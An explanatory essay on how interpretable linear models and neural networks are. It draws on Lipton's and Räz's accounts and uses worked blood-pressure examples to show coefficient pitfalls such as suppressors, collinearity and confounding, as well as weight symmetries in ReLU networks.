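# How interpretable are simple statistical models and neural networks, and does understanding them require words?

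## What does it mean to say that a person can interpret a model?

A predictive model is a rule that turns measurements into a prediction. For example, one model might predict a patient's blood pressure from age and weight, and another might estimate the probability of default from the details of a loan application. In machine learning, a computer fits the rule to past data, and interpretability is roughly the degree to which a person can understand the resulting rule. A popular claim is that simple statistical models such as logistic regression are interpretable, while neural networks are "black boxes", meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot reason about what happens in between.

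Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), grades the interpretability of common techniques in *Annexe 2* of its guidance. It rates linear regression as high, logistic regression as good, and neural networks as very low.

Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in computer science, questioned the view that linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 essay for the data-science site KDnuggets. A Google search for "neural network black box" had returned 2,410,000 results, against 600,000 for "logistic regression black box", and most of the pages in the second group mentioned logistic regression only as the interpretable alternative. Search counts are a crude measure, but few people in the field would dispute that the view is common. Lipton doubted that the large linear models practitioners actually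 use are any easier to understand than neural networks, without claiming that neural networks are easy. Lipton also distinguished interpretability from accuracy, because anyone can measure how often a model is right, even if the model is opaque.

### Linear models, neural networks and training

A linear model computes a constant plus a weighted sum of its features, the measurements that go into it. Here is a small one, with numbers invented for illustration:

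predicted blood pressure = 90 + 0.5 × age + 1.0 × BMI

The pressure is systolic, in millimetres of mercury. BMI is body mass index, a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. The numbers 0.5 and 1.0 are the model's coefficients. For a 30-year-old with a BMI of 25 the formula gives 90 + 15 + 25 = 130, and for a 60-year-old with a BMI of 30 it gives 90 + 30 + 30 = 150.

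Logistic regression handles yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has diabetes. It computes the same kind of sum, $s$, and turns it into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12.

A neural network chains many small calculations together. Each unit in the network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear step (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). The result, called an activation, passes to the units in the next layer. A toy network might have two units in its first layer, one that computes age + BMI and another that computes age + 3 × BMI, and a final unit that outputs 90 plus a quarter of each. The 30-year-old produces activations of 55 and 105, and an output of 130. The 60-year-old produces 90 and 150, and an output of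 150. The multipliers inside the network (1, 1, 1, 3, 0.25 and 0.25) are its weights. The nonlinear step changes nothing here because no sum falls below zero, but it matters a great deal in real networks, where the weights can number in the billions.

Training sets all of these numbers. A designer chooses the form of the model and supplies examples for which the right output is already known, and a procedure then looks for the numbers that bring the predictions close to those outputs. For linear regression the usual measure of closeness is the sum of the squared errors, and a formula delivers the best coefficients directly. For a neural network, the procedure typically starts from random weights and improves them by small steps:

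$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the error on the examples, $\nabla L$ for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the step size. The computer repeats this update many times. The designer then tests the model on examples not used in training.

### Four notions under one word

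In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a workshop paper that grew out of the essay, Lipton complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and he proposed several definitions.

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can take a model's input and parameters and work out the output in reasonable time. The blood pressure formula is easily simulatable, since most people can do two multiplications and two additions in their heads. The toy network is too, though perhaps with a pencil. A model stops being simulatable when the calculation gets too long. In the KDnuggets essay, Lipton asked what would happen if a diabetes model had a million features, and pointed to genomics as a field where very large feature sets are common. At five seconds per feature, working out one prediction by hand would take 58 days without sleep. Lipton conceded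 that "reasonable" time is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough that people can only disagree about it within a few orders of magnitude. No family of models is therefore inherently simulatable, and a big enough linear model is less transparent in this sense than a compact neural network.

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree may contain thousands of questions, but only a dozen of them apply to any one patient, so a person could follow every individual prediction without understanding the whole model. In a linear model, each prediction uses every coefficient that isn't zero, so following even one prediction means working through the whole model.

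Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning of its own. In the formula, age and BMI are things a doctor already records, 0.5 is the rise in the prediction for each extra year, and the calculation is addition. The 90 is less intuitive, because it is the prediction for someone whose age and BMI are both zero. The toy network is less decomposable, since age + 3 × BMI is not a quantity any doctor would recognise. Linear models can lose decomposability too. Practitioners often compress or transform their measurements before fitting, and a coefficient on "component 7 of the blood panel" means little to a doctor even if the arithmetic is simple. Lipton also warned that, even with plain features, a coefficient can change sign depending on which other features the model includes.

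Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. The squared error of the blood pressure model, plotted against its three numbers, forms a bowl with a single lowest point, provided that neither feature is an exact linear function of the other in the data. Anyone who refits the model to the same data will therefore get the same three numbers, and a mathematician can prove this before anyone collects the data. Deep networks, which have many layers, came with no such guarantee in 2016, and that has changed less than one might expect. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that people still train networks with methods discovered largely through trial and error. They argue that a theory is emerging, partly from simplified cases that researchers can solve exactly. They also point out that researchers can record every weight, activation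 and update during training. On their account, the obstacle is complexity rather than a lack of access, so "black box" is a slightly misleading name.

A post-hoc explanation is any information about a model's behaviour that someone produces after training, such as a sentence, a picture of what the model responds to, or a list of similar past cases. It doesn't have to show how the model works. For the 60-year-old, a doctor might receive the records of three patients of about the same age and BMI, with their measured pressures. Those records could be useful, though they would reveal nothing about the formula. Lipton remarked that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in this sense. People give reasons for their decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may be different from the one that produced the decision. Post-hoc explanations don't require anyone to give up a model's accuracy,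 but they can sound plausible and still be wrong.

### Which model comes out ahead

Lipton concluded that the popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks is true for some notions of interpretability and not others. Linear models have greater algorithmic transparency. Which kind of model is more simulatable depends on the models' size. Lipton thought that networks could be more decomposable, because they tend to work on raw or lightly processed features, whereas linear models often need heavily engineered ones to reach comparable accuracy. He cited a study of clinical records that he had done with two colleagues, in which linear models approached the accuracy of recurrent networks (which read measurements in sequence) only with hand-built features. Networks also do better on some kinds of post-hoc explanation, because their activations give people rich material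 to visualise, group or describe in words.

Lipton's definition of decomposability requires a model's parameters and calculations, as well as its inputs, to have intuitive meanings. A network that reads raw features meets only the requirement for inputs, so the point about decomposability is weaker than it looks. The clinical example shows that an accurate linear model may also fail the test, but for a different reason.

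The field seems to have accepted the qualification but kept the ranking. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still classes linear models as inherently interpretable "white boxes", but adds that correlated features, large size and obscure features complicate matters in most practical settings. The ICO likewise notes that linear regression can become less interpretable as the number of features grows. Lipton's labels are also used more widely than his definitions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) sorts models under the same three headings of transparency, but defines algorithmic transparency as the mathematical process from input to output being open to scrutiny. Any network with published weights would arguably meet that definition but not Lipton's.

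There is also no agreed formal definition of interpretability. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) call this an open question and propose a definition based on a particular user, who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and a limited capacity for computation. Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it does for the user. The model's output must depend only on those concepts, and the model must combine them in ways the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails this test for every person, even if each condition is clear. Much of this repeats decomposability and simulatability, but the definition now includes the person. That seems right, because a concept such as BMI is meaningful to a nurse but not to most ten-year-olds.

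### Understanding of a model, and understanding with it

People disagree about this partly because they want to understand different things. The philosopher Tim Räz, in *ML interpretability* (2024), separates understanding a model from using the model to understand something about the world. A reader who sees that the formula adds half a unit per year of age has understood the model. But the formula helps the reader learn whether ageing raises blood pressure in people only if the data and the choice of features were suitable. If the 0.5 were changed to 5, the model would be just as easy to follow, but it would predict a blood pressure of 265 for the 30-year-old, which would be a medical emergency.

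Some physicists make nearly the same distinction. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, reserve "interpretability" for the structure of a model and "explainability" for its connection to scientific knowledge. One of their examples involves no machine learning. Astronomers describe the density of dark matter around galaxies with simple formulas calibrated on simulations. They know how each parameter changes the curve but cannot explain why the curve has that shape. The three physicists think machine-learned models differ from classical ones only in scale, but by enough that they class deep networks as "barely interpretable".

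Räz uses the distinction to answer part of Lipton's case. Räz agrees that coefficients depend on the choice of features and that this is a real problem for people who want to learn about the world, but argues that it doesn't make the fitted function any harder to understand. This is a fair reply for an auditor who needs to know what a given model will do, but it is less useful to the many people who read regression results to learn about medicine. Räz concedes the point about size. Any model, including a linear one, becomes less interpretable as the number of features grows, so Räz concludes that interpretability is better treated as a matter of degree.

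Knowing what function a model computes is also different from knowing how the model computes it. The blood pressure formula and the toy network, for example, give identical outputs for every possible patient, since ¼ × (age + BMI) + ¼ × (age + 3 × BMI) = 0.5 × age + 1.0 × BMI. Someone who has the formula knows everything about what the network does, but may have no idea how it does it. Räz concentrates on the "what". People who want to challenge a prediction need to know what the model predicts, and nobody can ask why a model behaves in a certain way without first knowing that it does. A person can grasp a function by changing an input and watching the output, by drawing a graph, or by reading the form of the equation. All of these methods work unusually well for linear models. In the blood pressure formula, ten more years of age add 5 to the prediction at any age and any BMI, so a person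 who has explored the model over a small range of inputs knows how it behaves for the rest.

Simulatability does not guarantee this kind of understanding. A patient clerk could calculate a mid-sized network's predictions by hand for one case after another, get every one right, and still have no overall picture of how the predictions vary.

People understand a decision tree in yet another way, by seeing how it divides patients into groups, and Räz accepts from these differences that interpretability is several things. Räz denies that this makes the term ill-defined, which was Lipton's charge, and compares it to mathematical proof. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods but can still tell whether a given proof works. The comparison is convincing for the small models that Räz examines. Deep networks, according to Räz, have too many inputs, parameters, nonlinearities and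 interactions to score well on interpretability. Researchers have not yet agreed on a method of interpreting them that could be checked as a proof can.

### Where words come in

The first notion of interpretation that Lipton considered in the KDnuggets essay was an "intuitive" one, a natural-language explanation of how the model behaves. The diabetes model might come with a statement that the patient is likely to develop the disease because of high sugar intake and a large BMI, and that frequent exercise lowered the probability slightly. For a linear model, a short program could write such sentences by putting the largest contributions into a template, though Lipton doubted that the result would be faithful if the model were large. By 2016 text had become one of several forms of post-hoc explanation. In the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton added that researchers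 had so far avoided the question of what makes an explanation in words correct, and had sometimes simply asked people which explanations they preferred.

Simulatability requires no sentences, because a person can simulate the model just by multiplying and adding to get 150. Decomposability is less clear-cut, because somebody can usually name a part that has an intuitive meaning. Lipton illustrates decomposability with a decision tree whose nodes each correspond to a plain text description. Barbiero and colleagues also give their user a language, although it is a formal one.

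The sentence "the older patient's prediction is higher, mostly because of age" is true, since age accounts for 15 of the 20 units of difference between the two patients' predictions. Anyone with the formula could have written it, but nobody could use it to recover the formula or predict a third patient's blood pressure. No person can do the arithmetic for a network of a billion weights, and a sentence like this may be all that a person ever gets. The 2015 essay left open whether having the sentence would count as understanding the model, and whether someone who can already predict what a model will do understands it any better after putting it into words.

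## What do the coefficients of a linear model tell a reader?

Most people read a linear model one coefficient at a time. In the blood pressure formula, 90 + 0.5 × age + 1.0 × BMI, they correctly read the 0.5 as adding half a unit to the predicted blood pressure for each year of age. The formula alone doesn't establish that age matters less than BMI, or that growing a year older raises a person's blood pressure by half a unit, though readers often draw these conclusions.

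### Why linear models are easy to grasp

Räz attributes the appeal of linear models to four properties. First, they can be pictured geometrically. If age runs along one edge of a table and BMI along the other, the predictions form a flat, tilted board above it. Second, each coefficient has a direct meaning as the slope of the board in one direction. Third, the contributions are additive, so a reader can work out the part due to age without knowing the BMI. Fourth, the slope is the same everywhere, which is true only of linear models. The geometric picture is the first property lost as features are added, because nobody can draw a board over ten features, but Räz finds it implausible that this alone makes a model uninterpretable.

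Decision trees are easy to understand for different reasons than linear models. A small tree might predict 125 for everyone under 45, and for older patients either 138 or 150, depending on whether their BMI is below 28. Turning 45 raises the prediction by at least 13 units, but ageing from 46 to 60 doesn't change it. A reader therefore can't infer how the tree treats one group from how it treats another. Räz describes linear models as graspable from the bottom up, starting with small changes to one input, and trees as graspable from the top down, starting with the whole division into groups. Trees also have to stay small to be understood. A tree with enough branches can fit any finite dataset perfectly, but for a complicated dataset it would be too large for anyone to follow.

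A generalized additive model is closer to a linear one, but it replaces each straight line with a curve, so the prediction is a constant plus some function of age plus some function of BMI. The curve for age might be flat until 40 and then climb. The effect of changing age still doesn't depend on BMI, so an analyst can plot each curve separately, but no single number summarizes that effect. *Using Interpretable Machine Learning to Identify Baseline Predictive Factors of Remission*, a study of patients taking a drug for Crohn's disease, used these curves to find the value at which a measurement stops lowering the predicted risk and starts raising it.

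### Units and odds

Age and BMI have different units, so BMI's larger coefficient (1.0, compared with 0.5 for age) is little evidence that BMI matters more. If the hospital recorded age in decades, its coefficient would be 5 and every prediction would stay the same. Analysts often make coefficients comparable by multiplying each one by its feature's standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the average. With a standard deviation of 15 years for age and 4 for BMI, a typical difference in age moves the prediction by 7.5 units and a typical difference in BMI moves it by 4, so age looks more important. This kind of importance depends on the population as well as the formula. In a clinic where everyone is between 60 and 65, the standard deviation of age might be 1.5 years, and if BMI's were still 4, the same formula would make BMI look about five times as important as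 age.

Logistic regression adds another complication. Its sum, $s$, is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability $p$ that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$s = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

One more unit of a feature with coefficient $w$ adds $w$ to the sum, and so multiplies the odds by $e^w$. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which raises a 50% probability of disease to 67% but a 1.8% probability to only 3.6%. The slope is constant for the log-odds but not for the probability, which is what most patients would want to know. (Räz's analysis covers only models with continuous outputs, such as blood pressure.) The Crohn's study describes log-odds as language that clinicians know and understand well. Even so, a doctor who reads that a patient's odds have doubled needs the starting probability to judge how worried to be.

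### Holding the other features fixed

The full reading of the 0.5 is "one more year of age adds half a unit, if BMI stays the same". In the formula, anyone can keep BMI the same by entering the same number twice. In a real population, older people may tend to have higher BMIs. Suppose that the average BMI at a given age is 19 + 0.2 × age, and that an analyst has no BMI data and fits a model to age alone. With enough patients, the analyst will get

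90 + 0.5 × age + 1.0 × (19 + 0.2 × age) = 109 + 0.7 × age

The age coefficient rose from 0.5 to 0.7 because it now includes the pressure that goes with older people's higher BMI. In general, dropping a feature from a linear model shifts a remaining feature's coefficient by the dropped coefficient times the rate at which the dropped feature changes with the remaining one. Both age coefficients are correct, but 0.5 is the average difference in pressure per year of age among people with the same BMI, while 0.7 is the average difference regardless of BMI. The shorter model still predicts 130 for a 30-year-old with a BMI of 25. For a 60-year-old with a BMI of 30, it predicts 151 instead of 150 because it doesn't include BMI, which is slightly below average for this patient's age.

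The shift can be large enough to reverse a coefficient's sign. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, which may go with a higher or lower risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Some invented figures show how this can happen. Here, frail people are both more likely to get vaccinated and more likely to catch flu:

| | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
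|---|---|---|
| Frail people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Everyone else | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Total | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

At each level of frailty, vaccinated people have half the flu risk of unvaccinated people, yet they catch flu more often overall. A logistic regression that predicts flu from vaccination alone would give vaccination a positive coefficient. Adding frailty as a feature would make that coefficient negative.

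In logistic regression, omitting a feature can change the other coefficients even if that feature is unrelated to the other features. Suppose doctors assign a drug by fair coin toss, so who gets it doesn't depend on which of two equally large groups a patient belongs to. The drug raises recovery from 20% to 50% in one group and from 50% to 80% in the other, which quadruples the odds of recovery in each. In the two groups combined, recovery rises from 35% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by only about 3.4. The drug's coefficient is therefore 1.39 in a model that includes the group and 1.24 in a model that doesn't.

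Another problem, collinearity, arises when features move almost in step. Imagine that a dataset records both age and years since leaving school, and that nearly everyone in it left school at 18. The following three expressions, each of which could replace the age term in the blood pressure formula, then agree for nearly everybody:

- 0.5 × age
- 0.3 × age + 0.2 × years since school + 3.6
- 1.5 × age − 1.0 × years since school − 18

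The three versions fit the data almost equally well, so a few unusual patients may determine which one the computer returns. The last version has a negative coefficient for years since school, and a reader might be tempted to invent a reason for it. The versions also disagree about anyone unusual. For a 40-year-old who left school at 25, they give 20, 18.6 and 27. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, a brain-imaging study with only 96 images, also warns that collinearity leaves a model's performance intact but makes its weights less stable. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes related problems in additive models, which may fail to be uniquely determined in several ways, and urges restraint in calling them interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

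### Features that only cancel noise

A feature can have a large coefficient even though it is completely unrelated to the target, the quantity that the model predicts. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained this to neuroscientists, who often read the coefficients of a model fitted to brain recordings as a map of where in the brain something happens. In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with noise, such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the noise:

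$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}, \qquad \text{target} = \text{signal}$$

A linear model with coefficients $w_1$ and $w_2$ then predicts

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = w_1 \cdot \text{signal} + (w_1 + w_2) \cdot \text{noise}$$

To match the target every time, $w_1$ must be 1 and $w_1 + w_2$ must be 0, so $w_2$ is −1. The two coefficients are equally large, even though the second sensor doesn't detect the signal at all. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor. Removing $x_2$ would also make the predictions less accurate. If the signal and the noise are independent and have equal variance, the best model using only $x_1$ has a coefficient of 0.5, and its average squared error is half the variance of the signal.

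The uninformative feature can even have the larger coefficient. In another of their examples, a classifier uses two sensors to distinguish two conditions. Only the first sensor's average reading differs between the conditions, but the noise in the two sensors is correlated, and the best linear classifier gives the second sensor twice the coefficient of the first. The first sensor alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the right answer, the second alone has 0.04, and the best combination reaches 0.92. A surgeon who used large coefficients to locate a brain function might operate in the wrong place.

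*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model must compare each patient's pressure with the normal value for their age. If normal is 100 + 0.5 × age, then a pressure of 140 is 25 units too high for a 30-year-old but only 10 units too high for a 60-year-old. The model makes this adjustment by giving age a negative coefficient, which a careless reader will take to mean that getting older protects against the disease.

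The coefficient of −1 on $x_2$ does have a correct reading. If $x_2$ rises by one while $x_1$ stays the same, the noise has risen by one and the signal must have fallen by one, so the prediction should fall. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) therefore goes a little too far in concluding that examples like this refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. They do refute the belief that a large coefficient marks a feature related to the target. They also make it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature, because when only the noise rises, both sensors rise and the prediction doesn't change. The 2024 paper points out that this matters for fairness audits. A non-zero coefficient for sex in a hiring model could mean that the model exploits sex as a predictor of performance, or that it removes an irrelevant difference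 between the sexes from another feature.

### A correction, and its limits

The 2013 paper offers a remedy. For each feature $x_j$, the analyst computes

$$a_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j, \hat{y})}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{y})}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction, the covariance on top measures how far the feature and the prediction rise and fall together, and the variance below measures how much the predictions vary. In the two-sensor example the prediction equals the signal, so the corrected numbers are 1 for the first sensor and 0 for the second. Haufe and colleagues call the original coefficients a filter, because they extract the signal from the measurements, and the corrected numbers a pattern, because they show where the signal appears. People can read the filter as if it were the pattern only when the features are uncorrelated with one another, which the paper says is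 hardly ever true of brain data.

Unlike the coefficients, the pattern does not show which inputs the model uses. A hospital that relied on the pattern to decide which sensor to stop buying would make an expensive mistake, because the model needs the sensor that scores zero. The pattern does not reveal causes either. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025), which applied the correction to a model of bone strength, describes the result as covariance with the model's prediction, not as a causal effect or a measure of how strength responds to changes in the bone.

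*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examined methods of making features uncorrelated before fitting the model, using a two-feature problem much like the one above. Standard methods, which mix the original features into new ones, left the suppressor with a non-zero coefficient, and only one method removed its influence.

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend the correction from linear models to generalized additive models, whose curves can mislead in the same way. They also give some evidence that suppressors occur outside constructed examples. They found that a model of deaths among hospital patients used one feature that was uninformative on its own, and used another in the opposite direction to that feature's own association with death. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions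 in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to the small linear models that people fit around a single prediction of a complex model.

All these methods relate features to a prediction or a target one at a time. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) argue that this isn't enough, because some features are informative only in combination. For example, if two coin flips are each scored −1 or 1, neither flip alone gives any information about their product, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe score the flips 0 or 1 in their own example, which doesn't quite work because a single 0 already determines the product.

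Martin and Haufe's main example is a blood test for diabetes. The patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast, and the measured glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast accounts for more of the reading. A standard method of scoring features therefore gives breakfast a negative score, as if a big breakfast protected people from diabetes. People can tell this is absurd only because they already know that breakfast affects glucose but not whether someone has diabetes. When Martin and Haufe build this knowledge into the calculation, the score for breakfast disappears. Someone has to supply the causal knowledge, because it generally can't be learned from observations alone.

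### Coefficients and causes

Lipton recounts a medical case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who had asthma. In the data, these patients did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given such patients less of the treatment that had lowered their risk.

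A decade later, in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted an additive model to pneumonia records from 1989. After adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease, and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. In a logistic regression, 20% lower odds correspond to a coefficient of about −0.22. The researchers attribute such results to treatment. Their best evidence comes from newer intensive-care records, which include treatments. In those records, the predicted risk falls at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, where doctors use kidney replacement therapy more often. This makes the explanation more plausible for the asthma patients in 1989, but doesn't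 prove it.

Asthma was associated with survival in the pneumonia data, so it is not a suppressor, and a correction that looks for associations would leave it in place. More complex models don't avoid the problem. The 2025 paper reports that the effects hardly depend on the kind of model, so an accurate neural network would presumably learn them too. With a linear model, though, a doctor can see the minus sign next to asthma and ask about it. The coefficient is a very good guide to how asthma changes the model's prediction, even though it is a poor guide to how the disease affects a patient.

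Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the habit of reading every coefficient in a model as a causal effect. The name comes from medical papers, where the first table usually describes the patients and the second lists the coefficients. Even a well-designed analysis can invite the mistake. Suppose that age raises BMI, that both raise blood pressure, and that nothing else connects them. The coefficient of 1.0 for BMI in the blood pressure formula is then the whole effect of one more unit of BMI. The coefficient of 0.5 for age is only the part of age's effect that doesn't pass through BMI, and the whole effect is 0.7. The two coefficients look comparable in the table, but they measure different kinds of effect. An analyst interested in BMI has good reason to include age, since age affects both BMI and blood pressure. An analyst who wants the whole effect of age should leave BMI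 out. A single column of coefficients therefore can't give both whole effects, and a reader can't tell from the numbers which one the analyst wanted to estimate.

### Too many features, or unfamiliar ones

These problems get worse as a model gains features. With 500 features, each coefficient describes how the prediction changes with one feature while the other 499 stay fixed, and its value may depend on which of those others the analyst included. Some fitting procedures set most coefficients to exactly zero, which leaves fewer to read and makes the model easier to simulate by hand. But Haufe and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that a feature with a nonzero coefficient may still be a suppressor.

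Coefficients are also harder to interpret when features have been processed. BMI is weight divided by the square of height, so one more unit means about 2.9 kilograms for someone 1.70 metres tall and 3.6 kilograms for someone 1.90 metres tall. Its coefficient of 1.0 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed effect per kilogram. Analysts also add the square of a feature to fit a curve. If a model contains 0.1 × age + 0.004 × age², age can't increase while age squared stays the same, so a reader has to combine the two terms to find that an extra year adds about 0.34 units at age 30 and 0.58 at age 60.

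According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO chose logistic regression partly for interpretability, but sorted measurements such as the average age of a customer's accounts into ranges, each with its own yes-or-no feature. A change within a range does not affect the score, while crossing a boundary makes it jump. The model is therefore linear in its yes-or-no features but not in the measurements a customer would recognise.

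When the processing is itself linear, a reader can undo it. For example, a coefficient of 2 on "glucose + 3 × cholesterol" is the same as coefficients of 2 on glucose and 6 on cholesterol. A reader can't do this with ranges, squares and ratios, and has to understand the processing as well as the model.

### How much of the function stays understandable

Räz replies to Lipton that fragile coefficients leave the function itself as clear as before, and this reply applies to most of the cases above. A reader of the two-sensor model knows exactly what it will predict for any pair of readings, whether or not the second sensor is related to the signal. The three formulas with age and years since school are different functions, but each is clear. The reply also applies to the credit score. Lipton observes that customers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending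 as much as before. A customer who does this understands the model well enough to raise the score, even though they are no more able to repay a loan.

The reply is weaker against the objections about size, as Räz concedes, and about processing. Räz treats heavily processed features as a problem of learning about the world, which seems only half right. A patient who knows their height and weight has to work through the definition of BMI to find out how losing five kilograms would change the prediction, and that is a question about the function itself.

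Haufe's group would also object that few people read coefficients just to learn about a function. According to the 2024 paper, they usually want to check that a model is sound, discover something, or find out what to change to get a better outcome. All three aims depend on knowing how the data were generated, and the paper argues that no trained model, however simple, has an unambiguous interpretation without that knowledge.

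## Why are the weights of a neural network harder to read?

Someone who reads a coefficient as a cause may be badly wrong, but they can still see from it how a linear model's prediction changes with a feature. The weights of a neural network don't usually allow even that. The toy network described earlier, which gave the same outputs as the blood pressure formula, was an exception, because neither of its units ever computed a sum below zero. In the following network, which is the same size, the nonlinear step makes a difference:

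- h₁ = max(0, 0.1 × age + 0.2 × BMI − 9)
- h₂ = max(0, −0.1 × age + 0.2 × BMI + 1)
- predicted blood pressure = 120 + 10 × h₁ + 3 × h₂

The expression max(0, …) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. For the 30-year-old with a BMI of 25, the first sum is 3 + 5 − 9 = −1, so h₁ is 0. The second sum is −3 + 5 + 1 = 3, so h₂ is 3, and the prediction is 120 + 0 + 9 = 129. For the 60-year-old with a BMI of 30, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 1, so the prediction is 120 + 30 + 3 = 153.

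One more year of age lowers the younger patient's prediction by 0.3 and raises the older patient's by 0.7. Neither number appears among the weights, and no single weight could give the effect of age, because that effect differs between patients. To calculate it for one patient, a reader has to multiply the weights along each route from age to the output and add the results, leaving out any route that passes through a unit whose activation is zero. For the older patient, this gives 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7. The first unit's activation is zero for the younger patient, which leaves only −0.1 × 3 = −0.3.

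### A board with creases

If the predictions of a linear model form a flat, tilted board, the predictions of this network form a board with two straight creases. Each crease marks the patients for whom one of the units is just reaching zero. The creases divide the board into four flat pieces, and each piece has its own linear formula:

| Units above zero | Age + 2 × BMI | Age − 2 × BMI | Prediction |
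|---|---|---|---|
| Both | above 90 | below 10 | 33 + 0.7 × age + 2.6 × BMI |
| First only | above 90 | 10 or more | 30 + 1.0 × age + 2.0 × BMI |
| Second only | 90 or less | below 10 | 123 − 0.3 × age + 0.6 × BMI |
| Neither | 90 or less | 10 or more | 120 |

Mathematicians call a function like this piecewise linear. At a BMI of 25, the prediction falls from 132 at age 20 to 126 at age 40, then climbs to 140 at age 60 and 160 at age 80. At a BMI of 30, the creases lie at ages 30 and 70 instead. So around age 35, the prediction falls with age at a BMI of 25 but rises at a BMI of 30. A generalized additive model couldn't reproduce this, because its curve for age is the same at every BMI.

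A reader who has the table understands this network about as well as anyone can understand a model. But the table grows very quickly. A network with two features and one layer of 100 units can have up to 5,051 pieces. With 100 features, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In deeper networks the creases bend, because later units receive inputs that are already piecewise linear.

People can still examine one piece at a time. A saliency map, a common tool for image networks, shows which inputs would most affect the output if changed slightly. For the 30-year-old, the map would contain −0.3 and 0.6, the coefficients of a linear approximation around that patient. Lipton warned that such a map is only local, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. In this example, the map stays correct until the patient crosses a crease, which happens at age 40 if their BMI is 25.

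### Many sets of weights for one function

Two linear formulas that agree for every possible patient must have the same constant and the same coefficients. Neural networks are different. If the two units above swap places, along with all their weights, every prediction stays the same. So does every prediction if someone doubles the first unit's incoming weights and constant and halves its outgoing weight:

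h₁ = max(0, 0.2 × age + 0.4 × BMI − 18), with an outgoing weight of 5

For the 60-year-old, h₁ is now 6 instead of 3, and its contribution is still 30. Any positive factor works as well as two. With a factor of ten, the outgoing weight of the first unit would be 1, which is less than the second unit's 3, so we can't tell which unit matters more by comparing the original 10 with the 3. The coefficient for age also changes if a hospital records age in decades instead of years, but a reader can look up which one the hospital uses, whereas an activation inside a network has no unit of measurement.

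The three formulas with age and years since leaving school were different functions that happened to agree for nearly everyone in the data. Here the different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, so they would fit equally well however much data we collected.

A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and two such layers in about 13 trillion. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) credits this count to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) considered a broad class of smooth rules for rewriting the weights of networks with this nonlinear step. They proved that only reordering and rescaling preserve the function for all values of the weights. Since each unit has one free scaling factor, the function computed by the network above depends on only seven independent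 quantities, although the network has nine numbers.

Someone who sees only a network's predictions can recover much of the network. If they vary age at a BMI of 25, they will find that the slope changes at 40 and 60. At a BMI of 30, it changes at 30 and 70. Those four points are enough to draw both creases. Deng and colleagues describe research that uses this idea to reconstruct unknown networks, except for the order and scale of the units.

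Some networks can be changed in other ways without affecting their output. For example, a designer could replace the first unit with two identical copies whose outgoing weights are 4 and 6. Or they could add two new units that both compute max(0, BMI − 20), one with an outgoing weight of 5 and the other with −5. The contributions of these two units would always cancel, but because both would be active for most adults, someone inspecting the network might conclude that it had learned to detect a high BMI.

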